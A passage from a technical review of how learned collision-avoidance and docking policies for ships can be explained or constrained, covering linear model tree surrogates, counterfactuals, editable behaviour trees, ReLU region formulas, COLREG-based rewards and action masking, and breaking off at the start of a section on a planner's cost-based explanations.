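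In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, the group's first paper on trees, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) object that such methods can require too much computation for live use or can explain only one situation at a time. A local explanation describes the policy only around the vessel's present position and speed, but a supervisor deciding whether to intervene would also want to know what the policy would do 100 metres further on.

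They also object to programs that change one input at a time, because the altered inputs can place the vessel 10 metres from its berth and 200 metres from the quay on which the berth lies. The network was never trained on such a situation, so its response may have little to do with how it normally steers.

A later NTNU master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), applied LIME and SHAP to another policy with nine inputs and five commands. It obtained attributions for every command but left open how to use them in practice.

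### A formula in every leaf

A decision tree sorts situations with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the berth more than 50 metres away?" Each test, or split, compares one input with a threshold. The answers lead to an endpoint called a leaf, which holds a fixed answer in an ordinary tree. In a linear model tree, each leaf instead holds a formula that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant.

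To build the tree, Gjærum and colleagues recorded the policy's commands on simulated dockings from 800 starting points. The program that builds the tree tries a range of thresholds for an input. For each threshold, it fits one formula to the situations below it and another to those above, and it keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. It then splits the resulting groups in the same way until the tree reaches a set number of leaves or no acceptable split remains. Each leaf has five formulas, one per command. The formulas use eight of the nine inputs, leaving out the record of contact because it matters only during training.

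The program never revises a split, so it can miss a good split that becomes available only after a poor one. Finding the best possible tree would take far too long.

Once the tree exists, it runs alongside the policy. The network steers, and the tree receives the same inputs and supplies the explanation. For each input, the program multiplies the coefficient *w* in the current leaf by the input's value *x*, then divides by the combined size of all such products:

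share of input *i* = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (|*w*₁*x*₁| + |*w*₂*x*₂| + …)

This takes only a few multiplications, so the shares are available in real time.

An invented tree with two leaves shows how this works. It takes two inputs, the distance to the berth in metres and the speed in metres per second, and outputs one command, forward thrust in kilonewtons (kN). Its only split is at a distance of 50 metres. The vessel approaches at 2 metres per second.

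| | 51 m from the berth | 49 m from the berth |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the leaf | 50 − 20 × speed | 0.6 × distance − 10 × speed |
| Forward thrust | 10 kN | 9.4 kN |
| Share of distance | 0 | +60% |
| Share of speed | −100% | −40% |

This controller holds a steady speed far from the berth, and closer in it reduces thrust as the distance shrinks. Thrust barely changes between the two positions and speed stays the same, yet the explanation attributes the thrust to speed alone at the farther position and mostly to distance at the closer one. Gjærum and colleagues found that the attributions from their first tree also changed quickly.

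At 51 metres, distance has a share of zero, even though the leaf applies only because the distance is more than 50 metres. The calculation leaves out the splits, as the researchers acknowledge. It also leaves out the constant, 50, which is the largest number in the leaf's formula. If a leaf's formula consists only of a constant, the method gives no explanation.

The formula also gives no credit to an input whose value is zero. At the berth, the vessel's heading error and its distances to the berth should all be close to zero. In the first paper, the tree gave most of the credit at that stage to the obstacle's distance and direction. Gjærum and colleagues considered this correct because those inputs were changing while the distances to the berth were almost constant. But the formula does not measure change, and it would give little credit to inputs near zero even if the policy responded to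 them strongly.

### How closely the trees match

The first tree had 681 leaves. For the later paper, Gjærum and colleagues changed the tree-building program to search for splits in a set order, starting with the berth's position and the heading error, then the obstacle, then the vessel's speeds. The table gives the average difference between each tree's commands and the policy's, and one of the two azimuth thrusters represents both. The 681-leaf tree's figures come from a separate set of simulated dockings.

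| Tree | Leaves | Azimuth force | Azimuth angle | Tunnel force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 681 | 15.8 kN | 16.6° | 9.1 kN |
| Later paper, no set order | 467 | 11.9 kN | 7.9° | 3.8 kN |
| Later paper, set order | 100 | 4.6 kN | 3.4° | 1.8 kN |
| Later paper, set order | 312 | 3.6 kN | 2.5° | 1.3 kN |

With the set order, a tree with 100 leaves matched the policy better than one with 467 leaves built without it. The 312-leaf tree's average error in azimuth force is about 2 per cent of the force's 170 kN range. The set order also cut building time from 75 to 53 seconds for a 10-leaf tree and from 171 to 118 seconds for a 50-leaf tree. It removed the need for ten rounds of building a tree, using it to steer and collecting more data.

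The researchers chose the order of the tests to resemble the logic of a guidance system. The finished tree tests position before speed only because the program allowed no other order, so the order is not evidence of how the network processes its inputs.

Some errors are also much larger than the average. For the 312-leaf tree, the standard deviation of the error in azimuth force is 7.8 kN, more than twice the average error. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 1.25. The tree must therefore match the policy closely most of the time but miss by a wide margin at some moments, and a supervisor would need to know which moments those are.

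In the first paper, when the 681-leaf tree steered the vessel itself, it hit something about 3 per cent more often than the policy did. In runs where only the tree failed, the two had mostly behaved alike. They differed most in runs where the policy failed. The tree may have had too little data from those situations, or the policy may never have learned a workable strategy for them. In either case, the tree's explanations are least reliable when the policy is making the mistakes that an officer most needs to understand.

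Gjærum and colleagues suggest an alarm that alerts a supervisor when the tree and the policy disagree. An officer could use it without interpreting any attributions. But it would produce false alarms, because the first tree's errors were usually largest far from the harbour, where its commands followed the policy's but were noisy.

A tree that steered as well as the network could replace it, and the attributions would then come from the controller itself. Another NTNU thesis, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, suggests this for cases where an expert is satisfied with the tree's behaviour and transparency, and found the tree's attributions comparable to SHAP's. For docking, the network still performed better. The 467-leaf tree failed in one difficult docking that the network completed. The docking paper's text and figure caption contradict each other on whether the two ordered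 trees succeeded.

Even a tree that steered perfectly would be hard to read. The 312-leaf tree has about 14,000 coefficients and constants, compared with about 166,000 weights in the network. Gjærum and colleagues still accept that none of their trees is small enough for a person to understand as a whole.

### One display for developers, another for seafarers

Eight inputs and five commands give 40 attributions at every step. The two displays present these differently to suit their users. A developer looks for strange behaviour in recorded simulations, without time pressure. A seafarer is responsible for a real vessel, has several other screens to watch, and may have only a few seconds to decide whether to intervene.

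The developer's display plots the inputs, the commands, and the attributions for each command over the whole docking. Shading on the command plots marks the difference between the policy's output and the tree's, so a developer can see where the explanation deserves little trust.

The seafarer's display shows the vessel in the harbour, with the thruster forces and angles drawn on it and the total force and turning effect alongside. It reduces the 40 attributions to four numbers, labelled distance to berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The program ignores the attributions' signs, adds up each input's attributions across the five commands, and combines related inputs.

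Four figures are quick to read, but they lose much of their meaning without signs. In the invented example at 49 metres, distance pushes the thrust up and speed pushes it down. Without signs, the officer would see only that distance matters more than speed. The figures also no longer show which thruster an input affects. Gjærum and colleagues warn that a high figure for velocity means only that velocity influenced the commands, not that the vessel is moving fast. An officer glancing at a bar labelled "velocity" could easily read it as the vessel's speed.

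The description of the seafarer's display mentions no equivalent of the developer's shading. If there is none, the officer would see the tree's explanation without knowing whether the tree agreed with the policy at that moment. A single warning light could show whether the two agree.

No seafarer tested the display. The researchers based it on their own account of what an operator knows and needs, and they list evaluation by both groups of users as future work.

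A similar display for collision avoidance would need different groups, perhaps one for each target ship. It would then resemble the Osaka intention plot, except that its numbers would come from an imitation of the policy. Traffic would also be a problem for the tree. Six targets with ten numbers each, as in the Osaka system, make 60 inputs. If the program listed the same ships in a different order, a test on "ship 3's bearing" would apply to another ship, and the same situation could reach a different leaf. The Osaka networks treat all targets alike, so the order of the targets makes no difference.

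### What would have changed the command

An attribution does not explain to an officer why the policy chose one command and not another. The Trondheim group's next method, presented in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), addresses this question with counterfactuals, statements of the form "if the situation had differed in this way, the command would have been that".

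The program starts from the leaf that contains the present situation and ranks the other leaves by how many branches separate them from it. In each nearby leaf, it searches for a situation that differs little from the present one, preferably in only a few inputs, but leads to a very different command. If the user asks about a particular command, the program is meant to look for a situation that leads to a similar one. The formula printed for this case would push the result away from the requested command, probably because of a sign error.

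The program then gives the altered situation to the policy network and reports the network's command. Because the tree only finds the situation, an error in the tree can make the example unhelpful, but the reported command is still the one the network would issue in that situation. For the docking policy, with its 312-leaf tree, this took 0.036 seconds on average.

In the crossing worked through earlier, a counterfactual might read "If the target had been two miles further north, own ship would have held her course." The target would then have crossed three miles ahead, with a DCPA of about 2.1 miles. An officer could compare this with the distance at which they would have acted. A counterfactual could also show that a reference to Rule 15 was false, if the network still turned when the same target approached from port.

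The altered situation has to be physically possible, but the method does not guarantee this. The researchers illustrate the problem with a pendulum whose free end has two coordinates. Changing only one of them almost always puts the end somewhere the rod cannot reach. They solve this by describing the pendulum with an angle, but they expect docking to be much harder. Collision avoidance would have the same problem, because the DCPA follows from the positions and velocities of the two ships. A program that changed only the DCPA would describe an encounter that could not happen.

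If a small change in the situation would produce a very different command, the policy may be unstable there. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) describes researchers using the size of the change needed to assess a robot controlled from camera images. If an image has to change a lot before the robot behaves differently, the controller is probably robust.

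Counterfactuals show where the policy's behaviour changes, but not why the chosen manoeuvre is better than the officer's alternative. A planner that scores every manoeuvre could compare the two directly. Gjærum and colleagues presented their docking example as a table of changes in inputs and commands. They left the question of whether such explanations improve understanding for future work.

### A tree that experts can edit

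In *Development of Explainable Ai Models Through Behavior Tree Transformation*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jeon, Kim and colleagues at Inha University in South Korea go further by letting experts change the surrogate. The policy avoids obstacles, mainly illustrated by icebergs and large ice floes on Arctic routes. The abstract does not mention the COLREGs, which place duties only on vessels.

The researchers trained the policy with TD3, a successor to the DDPG algorithm used in the Osaka system. TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates, so the policy is less likely to learn actions whose value has been overestimated. The researchers then converted the policy into a decision tree, and the decision tree into a behaviour tree.

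Programmers of robots and computer games use behaviour trees to organise actions. Some nodes in the tree run a sequence of steps and stop if one fails. Others try alternatives in order until one succeeds. A simple tree for avoiding ice might first try the sequence "Is there ice within 2 km? Is it on the port bow? Turn to starboard", and otherwise follow the planned route. An expert who thought 2 km too close could change the number, or add another sequence, without changing the rest of the tree.

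In the final step, the researchers retrain the original network by imitation learning, so that it learns to reproduce the edited tree's actions. An expert could then correct a policy without working out which change to the reward would produce the desired behaviour.

According to the abstract, simulations confirmed that experts could interpret and modify both kinds of tree and that the conversions preserved the policy's performance. The abstract gives no figures, does not describe any specific modification and does not mention tests with seafarers. The conference lists the work only as a technical presentation.

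It would also matter whether the edited behaviour tree or the retrained network steers the ship. If the tree steers, its tests and actions are the actual reasons for the manoeuvre. The retrained network only imitates the tree, so it may follow the expert's correction only approximately. An officer who had changed 2 km to 3 km would need to check that the network now turned at 3 km, including in situations that were rare during retraining.

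Results from outside shipping suggest that success depends on the task and the kind of tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) converts trained networks into short, editable programs. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, but failed to control two others that had to walk or hop.

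In the Atari games, trees that tested one input at a time performed much worse, even with many nodes, than the successful trees, which could also test the difference between two inputs, such as an object's present and previous positions. Collision avoidance depends heavily on such differences, since risk comes from how two ships move relative to each other. A tree that tests single inputs would probably stay small only if those inputs included measures such as the DCPA and the bearing.

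### Matching commands, wrong reasons

A surrogate learns from the policy's commands, and different reasons can produce the same commands. Docking provides a simple example because the berth is on the quay. During a straight approach, the distance to the berth and the distance to the nearest obstacle can be the same number. Suppose the policy's forward thrust follows this formula:

thrust = 0.6 × distance to berth − 10 × speed

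A surrogate that used the distance to the obstacle instead would match the policy perfectly on every such approach. Its display would give 'obstacle' a large share and 'distance to berth' none.

Now suppose the berth is 40 metres away, the speed is 2 metres per second, and a barge lies 20 metres ahead. The policy's formula gives 4 kN of forward thrust, while the surrogate's gives 8 kN astern. An officer who had watched the 'obstacle' figure on earlier approaches would expect the vessel to brake for the barge, but the policy would drive the vessel towards it. To choose between the formulas, the program that builds the surrogate would need situations in which the two distances differ, so more recordings of clear approaches would not help.

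A rare kind of encounter may never get its own leaf, because the program that builds the tree accepts a split only if each side receives a minimum number of recorded samples. This minimum prevents the tree from fitting accidental details.

Suppose the recordings of a collision-avoidance policy contain 10,000 steps with a ship crossing from starboard. In 60 of them, another ship is overtaking to starboard and the policy holds its course. In the rest, it turns to starboard. If each leaf of the surrogate tree needs at least 100 samples, the 60 steps have to share a leaf with ordinary crossings, and the surrogate may recommend a turn in all of them. It would then match the policy in 99.4 per cent of the 10,000 steps, but in none of the 60 with an overtaking ship.

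The developers could report the 99.4 per cent truthfully, and the officer would have no reason to doubt it. An alarm that sounds when the policy and the tree issue different orders would catch this case. It would not catch the wrong formula for thrust until the barge was already there, because the policy and the tree would agree exactly up to that point.

### Reading the formula from the network itself

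In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2025) of the University of York derive rules directly from the policy's network instead of using a surrogate. They argue that a simplified copy of a policy loses performance and may not reflect how the original makes its decisions, so nobody can use it to guarantee the original's safety.

It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves as a single linear formula. The points at which units switch divide all possible situations into regions, each with its own formula.

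A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show this. The input *d* is the DCPA in miles, and the output is degrees of starboard rudder:

rudder = max(0, 3 − *d*) + 2 × max(0, 1 − *d*)

If the DCPA, *d*, is 3 miles or more, both units are off and the rudder stays amidships. Between 1 and 3 miles, only the first unit is on, and the rudder order is 3 − *d* degrees. Below 1 mile, both are on, and the order is 5 − 3*d* degrees. In the worked crossing, *d* is 0.7 miles, so the order is 2.9 degrees. An exact explanation would be that the order follows 5 − 3*d* because the DCPA is below 1 mile, and that the rudder would have stayed amidships at 3 miles or more.

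The result looks like a linear model tree, with conditions and a formula for each region. But its conditions and coefficients come from the policy's own weights, so they hold in rare encounters as well as common ones. In the barge example, the coefficients would show whether the policy was using the distance to the berth or to the obstacle, even on approaches where the two distances were equal.

The York method does not appear to have been tried on a vessel. The 2025 conference abstract mentions autonomous ships as an example of systems with learned policies. The abstract of the 2026 preprint, *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, refers only to autonomous systems. Neither abstract reports a test on a real or simulated ship.

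The Trondheim policy would be a natural candidate. Its two hidden layers have 400 ReLUs each, and only the final function, which keeps the commands within limits, is curved. The Osaka actor with attention would not qualify, because it computes its attention weights with exponentials and multiplies them by the ships' features.

The main obstacle would be the number of regions, since the first layer of the Trondheim network, with nine inputs, could in principle create more than 10¹⁷. According to *Arturs Berzins*, a project page from the LOGML summer school on geometry and machine learning, extracting all the regions of such networks has been difficult in practice because there are so many combinations.

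Explaining a single moment requires only the current region, which a program can find by running the network once and noting which units are on. But the region's boundaries could involve hundreds of conditions, each combining all nine inputs. The region might also be so small that the vessel would leave it within seconds, and the officer would then need a new formula.

Someone would have to shorten those conditions before an officer could use them, and check that the shorter version was still true. The shortened conditions would still concern distances, speeds and angles. An officer would find no condition showing whether the policy treated own ship as the give-way vessel, unless the designers had made that role part of the policy.

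## Building the collision regulations into the policy

Designers can build the role of give-way ship into a learned policy through the reward, so that training favours manoeuvres that follow the COLREGs. They can also put a program between the network and the controls that removes actions the rules forbid. According to *Sim2Sea* (2026), most work that combines ship control with navigation shapes the reward, either around the COLREGs or around velocities that would lead to a collision. But only removing forbidden actions gives an officer a rule-based reason that is certain to be true.

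### A reward made of risk

Larsen and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm behind the Trondheim docking agent, to train a policy that steers a simulated supply ship along a path among moving ships and fixed obstacles. They found the rules too ambiguously worded to put into a reward directly, so they penalised collision risk instead. Because the rules exist to reduce risk, a policy that avoids the right kinds of risk should end up following them.

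For every target within the 1,500-metre sensor range, the program calculates a collision risk index between zero and one:

index = 0.3 × √(DCPA factor × TCPA factor) + 0.3 × distance factor + 0.2 × bearing factor + 0.2 × approach factor

The DCPA factor is 1 at 320 metres or less and falls to zero at 1,500 metres. The TCPA and distance factors work in a similar way. Because the formula multiplies the DCPA and TCPA factors, a target that will pass 1,500 metres or more away adds nothing to that term, however soon it passes. At each step, the penalty to own ship is ten times each target's index, added up over all targets. The program then weighs this penalty against the reward for following the path.

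The bearing and approach factors do most of the work of the rules. The bearing factor treats the two sides of own ship differently:

| Target's bearing from the bow | To starboard | To port |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.44 |
| 90° | 0.44 | 0 |
| 135° | 0.11 | 0 |

In a head-on encounter, a 45-degree turn to starboard puts the target on the port bow and cuts the factor to 0.44, while the same turn to port leaves it at 1. The starboard turn, which Rule 14 requires, is therefore penalised less.

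The approach factor is the share of the target's speed that points towards own ship. It is positive when own ship is ahead of the target and negative once the target is moving away, so passing astern lowers the index. Larsen and colleagues added this factor because the other factors did not do enough to deter own ship from crossing ahead. They also moved weight away from the DCPA and TCPA, which the literature emphasises, until the policy behaved as they wanted.

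### What a perfect score covers

The researchers then tested the policy in three two-ship encounters: head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port. They varied the target's starting angle and course by up to five degrees either way over 100 runs. The policy behaved correctly every time, though the paper gives no numerical definition of correct behaviour. For simulations based on recorded traffic near Trondheim, the paper shows example tracks but doesn't report how often the policy complied with the COLREGs. Larsen and colleagues point out that the rules often do not define the right action in such traffic.

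Five degrees is a narrow range, and an earlier policy with some of the same reward terms shows why that matters. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that it reliably turned to starboard in head-on encounters and passed astern of crossing ships when it reasonably could. But when the target approached from an angle of more than 45 degrees, the policy crossed ahead with a good margin because, the paper explains, this resolved the conflict without a sharp turn.

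Rule 15 has no cut-off at 45 degrees, so the policy had learned something that agreed with the rule over only part of the rule's range. Larsen and colleagues' policy may have no such cut-off, but tests that vary the angle by five degrees could easily miss one.

Moving a ship from port to the same angle on the starboard side changes the risk index by at most about 0.12, on a scale that runs to one. Most of the penalty comes from nearness and closing speed, which count the same on both sides. Own ship therefore still loses reward when a target crosses from port, even though she should hold her course under Rule 17, which this reward is not meant to cover. A faithful explanation of a starboard turn would be that it lowered an expected risk penalty, which is somewhat higher for ships to starboard. Although this is still not Rule 15, it is closer to it than anything the Osaka reward allows.

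A reward can encode a rule more exactly. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the COLREGs as a logical formula and penalises the policy for each violation. The program can check compliance only after the ship has had time to manoeuvre, so the penalty arrives late. However exact the formula, training only discourages violations, and the finished network can still commit them.

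Researchers can be too quick to name a rule. *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with a compliance term in its reward. It shows the policy turning to starboard in a crossing and attributes the turn to Rule 15. But the printed coordinates put the target on own ship's port bow, so own ship should have stood on. The printed formula also subtracts 500 points when the ship satisfies the COLREGs, although the text describes a reward for compliance. Both may be misprints, but the paper gives no compliance rate and leaves to future work the experiment that would show whether the compliance term had any effect.

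### Removing the forbidden actions

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) use action masking, in which a separate program works out which rule applies and removes the actions that would break it before the network chooses. The network, also trained with PPO, picks an action every ten seconds from combinations of seven accelerations and seven rates of turn.

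The program needs rules it can compute, so Krasowski and Althoff wrote them in temporal logic. Ordinary logic can state that own ship is turning. Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "always", "at some moment within this period" and "until". In words, their crossing rule is:

*Always: if a crossing persists, then within 130 seconds own ship has turned at least 20 degrees to starboard, and at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds from now the ships are no longer on a collision course.*

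Every term in the rule is a test on positions, courses and speeds. A crossing exists when the ships are on a collision course that would bring them together within seven minutes, the target bears between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard, and the target is heading across own ship's course from right to left. A "collision course" includes any pass closer than twice the target's length.

A statechart, a diagram of states with conditions for moving between them, tracks which rule applies. It has six states: no encounter, stand-on, crossing, head-on, overtaking and emergency. Krasowski and Althoff prove that two ships can never meet the conditions for more than one kind of encounter at once. A display connected to the statechart would therefore never have two rules to show at the same time.

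### One crossing, state by state

In a variant of the earlier worked crossing, the target starts 5 miles east and 5 miles north of own ship, so that the two would collide after 25 minutes. Both ships are 175 metres long, the length of the container ship in the Munich simulations. The distances below come from a simplified calculation.

**No encounter.** For about 18 minutes, the collision is too far off for any rule to apply. The mask leaves every ordinary action available, including a turn to port, so we can't use it to explain any turn own ship makes during this period.

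**Crossing.** About seven minutes before the collision, with the ships two miles apart, all three conditions hold. The mask now allows only starboard turns that reach at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. Two of the available rates of turn are fast enough, giving 27 and 41 degrees. (This takes one printed rate, 0.06 radians per second, as a misprint for 0.006.)

The program simulates each turn, assuming that the target holds her course and speed. It approves the turn if own ship stays outside a safety margin around the target throughout and the ships are no longer on a collision course at the end. If 40 seconds of turning is not enough, the program tries longer manoeuvres, adding more turning, a steady course or an increase in speed, up to a limit of 200 seconds. In this example the smaller turn raises the DCPA from zero to about 830 metres and the larger one to about 1,200 metres. Both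 should pass the check, and the network chooses between them.

**No encounter again.** After the turn, the ships are no longer on a collision course, so the mask allows every ordinary action. The network could turn straight back towards the north, which would restore the collision course, and the mask would then require another turn to starboard. The network may learn in training not to do this, but the mask doesn't prevent it. An officer, by contrast, has to keep checking that the manoeuvre is working until the other ship is past and clear.

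**Emergency.** If the target turns towards own ship at a late stage, it is no longer safe to assume she will hold her course, so the program calculates every position she could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on her speed and acceleration. After three minutes, this area extends roughly 700 metres to either side of the point she would reach by carrying on. If the area overlaps the track own ship would follow by holding course, the statechart enters the emergency state.

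In an emergency, a conventional controller takes over from the network. It turns the ship 90 degrees if the target is nearly ahead and facing the ship, speeds up if the target is coming from almost astern and speed alone would avoid a collision, and otherwise steers behind the target's stern. The COLREGs do not define the least risky emergency action, so Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that these manoeuvres minimise risk.

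If the target had come from port instead, own ship would have entered the stand-on state, in which the mask only allows her to hold course and speed. She would have held both until the encounter ended, her duty changed or an emergency began.

### Violations, collisions and arrivals

Krasowski and Althoff compared three policies. The first had no rule term in its reward. The second had the rule term from the 2020 policy that crossed ahead beyond 45 degrees, and the third had the same term but also trained with the mask. They trained ten copies of each and tested them on about 600 encounters held back from a set of 2,000 constructed ones. They also tested them on 49 encounters from ship-tracking data recorded off the US coast in January 2019, replacing one of the two ships in each encounter with one steered by the policy.

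| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constructed encounters* | | | |
| No rule term | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule term in reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rule term, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Rule term, trained with mask | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |
| *Recorded encounters* | | | |
| No rule term | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule term in reward | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
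| Rule term, mask added after training | 82.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Rule term, trained with mask | 78.2% | 0 | 0 |

The rule term in the reward made little difference. It cut violations by about 15 per cent in the constructed encounters, but in the recorded ones the policy with the term broke the rules slightly more often than the policy without it. These counts should be read with some caution, because every ten-second step in which a stand-on ship fails to hold her course counts as a separate violation. Krasowski and Althoff did not test Larsen and colleagues' risk index, so the results are not direct evidence about it.

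The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the same definitions are used to mask actions and to count violations. The absence of collisions is a real result, but the targets in the constructed encounters were easy to predict because they held nearly steady courses and speeds.

Adding the mask to a trained policy nearly halved its rate of reaching the goal in the constructed encounters, but the loss was small in the recorded encounters, which were less critical. Krasowski and Althoff think the mask pushed the ship into situations that were rare in the network's training. An owner could not count on getting truthful rule messages from an existing policy just by adding a mask.

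The guarantee holds only for two power-driven ships on the open sea. It does not cover fixed obstacles, traffic lanes, or the fishing and sailing vessels to which other priorities apply. Krasowski and Althoff left out a third ship because the COLREGs can require own ship to hold her course for one target and turn for another, without specifying which duty comes first. The method therefore does not cover the trap described earlier, with one ship crossing and another overtaking to starboard.

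### What a display could truthfully claim

In the crossing state, a display could show "Turn to port excluded: crossing from starboard, own ship gives way". This message is true whatever the network has learned, because the exclusion is built into the policy. It also lets the officer correctly predict that own ship would hold her course for a target crossing from port.

Such a message explains more in some states than in others. In the stand-on state it explains the action completely, because the network had no other action to choose. In the crossing state it explains why the ship turned to starboard by at least 20 degrees, but not why the network chose 41 degrees rather than 27. When there is no encounter, the message has nothing to report, and the network's choice is as hard to understand as that of any other learned policy.

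The officer also can't tell from the message whether the rule changed the action, since the network might have selected a turn to starboard without the mask. The program could check this by recording which action the network ranked highest before masking. If that was a turn to port, the display could add that the rule had overridden it. A supervisor would probably want to know if this happened often.

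"The rule" in these messages is Krasowski and Althoff's version of it, with thresholds they chose. An officer might think that the duty to give way begins well before the last seven minutes, and could take the absence of a message from the mask until then to mean that the system had detected no risk. The display would have to show the thresholds, or the officer would have to learn them in training.

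The message can also be wrong if the data behind it are inaccurate. Krasowski and Althoff assume that the program knows the target's position, course and speed exactly. A faster ship converging on own ship from the right counts as crossing if she bears 112 degrees to starboard, so own ship must turn. At 113 degrees she counts as overtaking, and own ship must hold her course. A radar error of one degree could therefore reverse both the message and the permitted actions, and nothing on the screen would show that the rule was wrong.

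Other designs correct the network's choice instead of limiting it beforehand. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), the trained policy outputs a proposed action, and an optimisation program then selects the action the vessel carries out, using safety constraints and a reference based on the COLREGs. An explanation drawn from the network alone, such as an attention weight, would therefore describe an action the vessel may not have taken.

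### What the other ship can see

The officer on the target ship sees only own ship's movements, not these messages. A correct turn can still cause an accident if that officer also manoeuvres without having noticed it.

In *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues list both collisions and small-angle avoidance as unsafe behaviours that a policy may try during training. They argue that penalties and limits on actions prevent only some of this behaviour. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), which concerns a conventional planner, interprets Rule 8 as favouring course changes over speed changes where there is room.

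To train or test a policy for visible turns, researchers have to define Rule 8's "readily apparent" as a number. Krasowski and Althoff use 20 degrees, but their formal rule and their mask apply it differently. The formal rule adds up the change of course since the encounter began and allows 130 seconds for it. Four turns of five degrees, half a minute apart, would satisfy it, although they are the kind of succession of small alterations that officers should avoid under Rule 8. The mask excludes them because it requires the whole 20 degrees within 40 seconds. A researcher grading an unmasked policy by the formal rule alone could therefore pass a manoeuvre that the other ship might miss.

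Even a turn of 20 degrees in 40 seconds may not be apparent at night. In the crossing above, the target's officer first sees own ship's green starboard light. The light stays green after a 27-degree turn, which leaves the target on own ship's starboard bow, and after a 41-degree turn, which brings own ship's bow almost round to the target but not past her. In both cases the officer would have to notice the turn from the white masthead lights or on radar. Testing whether the coloured light changes would be closer to what officers look for, at least in crossings like this one.

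Many rewards include a smoothing term, which can discourage visible turns. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control* penalises the square of the rate of turn, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning* penalises the square of the control input. Such terms discourage a policy from swinging the rudder back and forth, but a penalty on the squared rate of turn also favours a slow turn over a fast one through the same angle. The table sums the squared rate, in degrees per second, over each second of turning.

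| Manoeuvre | Smoothing penalty | 20° within 40 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| One turn of 30°, at 1° per second | 30 | Yes |
| One turn of 30°, at 0.25° per second | 7.5 | No |
| One turn of 5°, at 1° per second | 5 | No |
| Six turns of 5°, a minute apart, at 1° per second | 30 | No |

The penalty for the bold turn is four times that for the same change of course made slowly, and at least as large as that for six small turns. The smoothing term therefore gives the policy no incentive to prefer the manoeuvre that Rule 8 calls for, and some incentive to avoid it. A fixed penalty for starting each alteration would make the total penalty highest for the six small turns. It would not separate the first three rows, so the designer would also need to set a minimum size and rate of turn, as in the mask.

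Reports on recent policies seldom give enough detail to judge how visible the turns were. Zhao and colleagues describe their ship's turns as smooth and treat this as a merit, but they give no figures for how large the turns were or how quickly they developed. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for learned navigation, uses a reward with terms for reaching the goal, colliding, passing too close and leaving the area, but none for the COLREGs or the size of a turn. When ships approach each other fast, the penalty for passing too close begins only about a minute before they would meet, so a policy could score well with turns that come too late for the other ship's officer to rely on.

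## Comparing the chosen manoeuvre with one the officer expected

When an officer asks why the system rejected another manoeuvre (the foil), an action mask can explain the choice only if a rule forbids the foil. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display that explains such choices more generally and showed it to four experienced deck officers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*.

The system behind their display is a model-predictive planner, not a learned policy. It calculates a set of costs for every manoeuvre it considers, so the display can take its reasons directly from those costs. A learned policy has no such set of costs, and its designers would have to add several things before it could give officers the same kind of explanation.

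### Seven costs for every candidate

A model-predictive planner simulates a range of possible manoeuvres, scores each one, carries out the start of the best and then repeats the process. Jose and colleagues used a well-known maritime version called simulation-based model-predictive control (SB-MPC). Each candidate manoeuvre applies a fixed change to the course and speed the autopilot would otherwise follow. For each candidate, the program predicts the tracks of own ship and the other ships, then adds up seven penalties.

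The planner adds up seven costs for each candidate manoeuvre and picks the candidate with the lowest total. One cost is for the risk of collision with other ships. Two concern the COLREGs, one for breaking them and one for switching between ways of handling an encounter. Two more grow with the departure from the autopilot's speed and course, and the last two grow with the change from the speed and course of the previous step.

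Own ship follows this candidate for only five seconds before the planner starts again with new positions. The displayed track is therefore the best candidate at one moment, and the ship may end up somewhere else. Jose and colleagues accept this because the candidates show most clearly what the planner is evaluating at the time.

### Choosing the foil

The display compares the chosen manoeuvre with two alternatives, called foils. The first is the original route, with no avoiding action. The second has a particular characteristic: a lower speed, a turn to port, a turn to starboard, or a course closer to or farther from the original route. If many candidates share that characteristic, the program uses the one with the lowest objective-function value.

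If the officer asks about turning to port, it is fairer to compare the chosen manoeuvre with the turn to port that the planner rates best. In the crossing worked through earlier, a 15-degree turn to port would bring the two ships within about 0.13 miles of each other, and almost any manoeuvre looks good beside that. A 45-degree turn to port would leave 1.8 miles. The best-rated turn may still differ from the one the officer had in mind, so the display needs to show its track as well as its name.

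A supervisor would normally choose the characteristic. For each encounter in their study, Jose and colleagues picked a characteristic they thought a seafarer was likely to ask about.

### From a cost to a sentence

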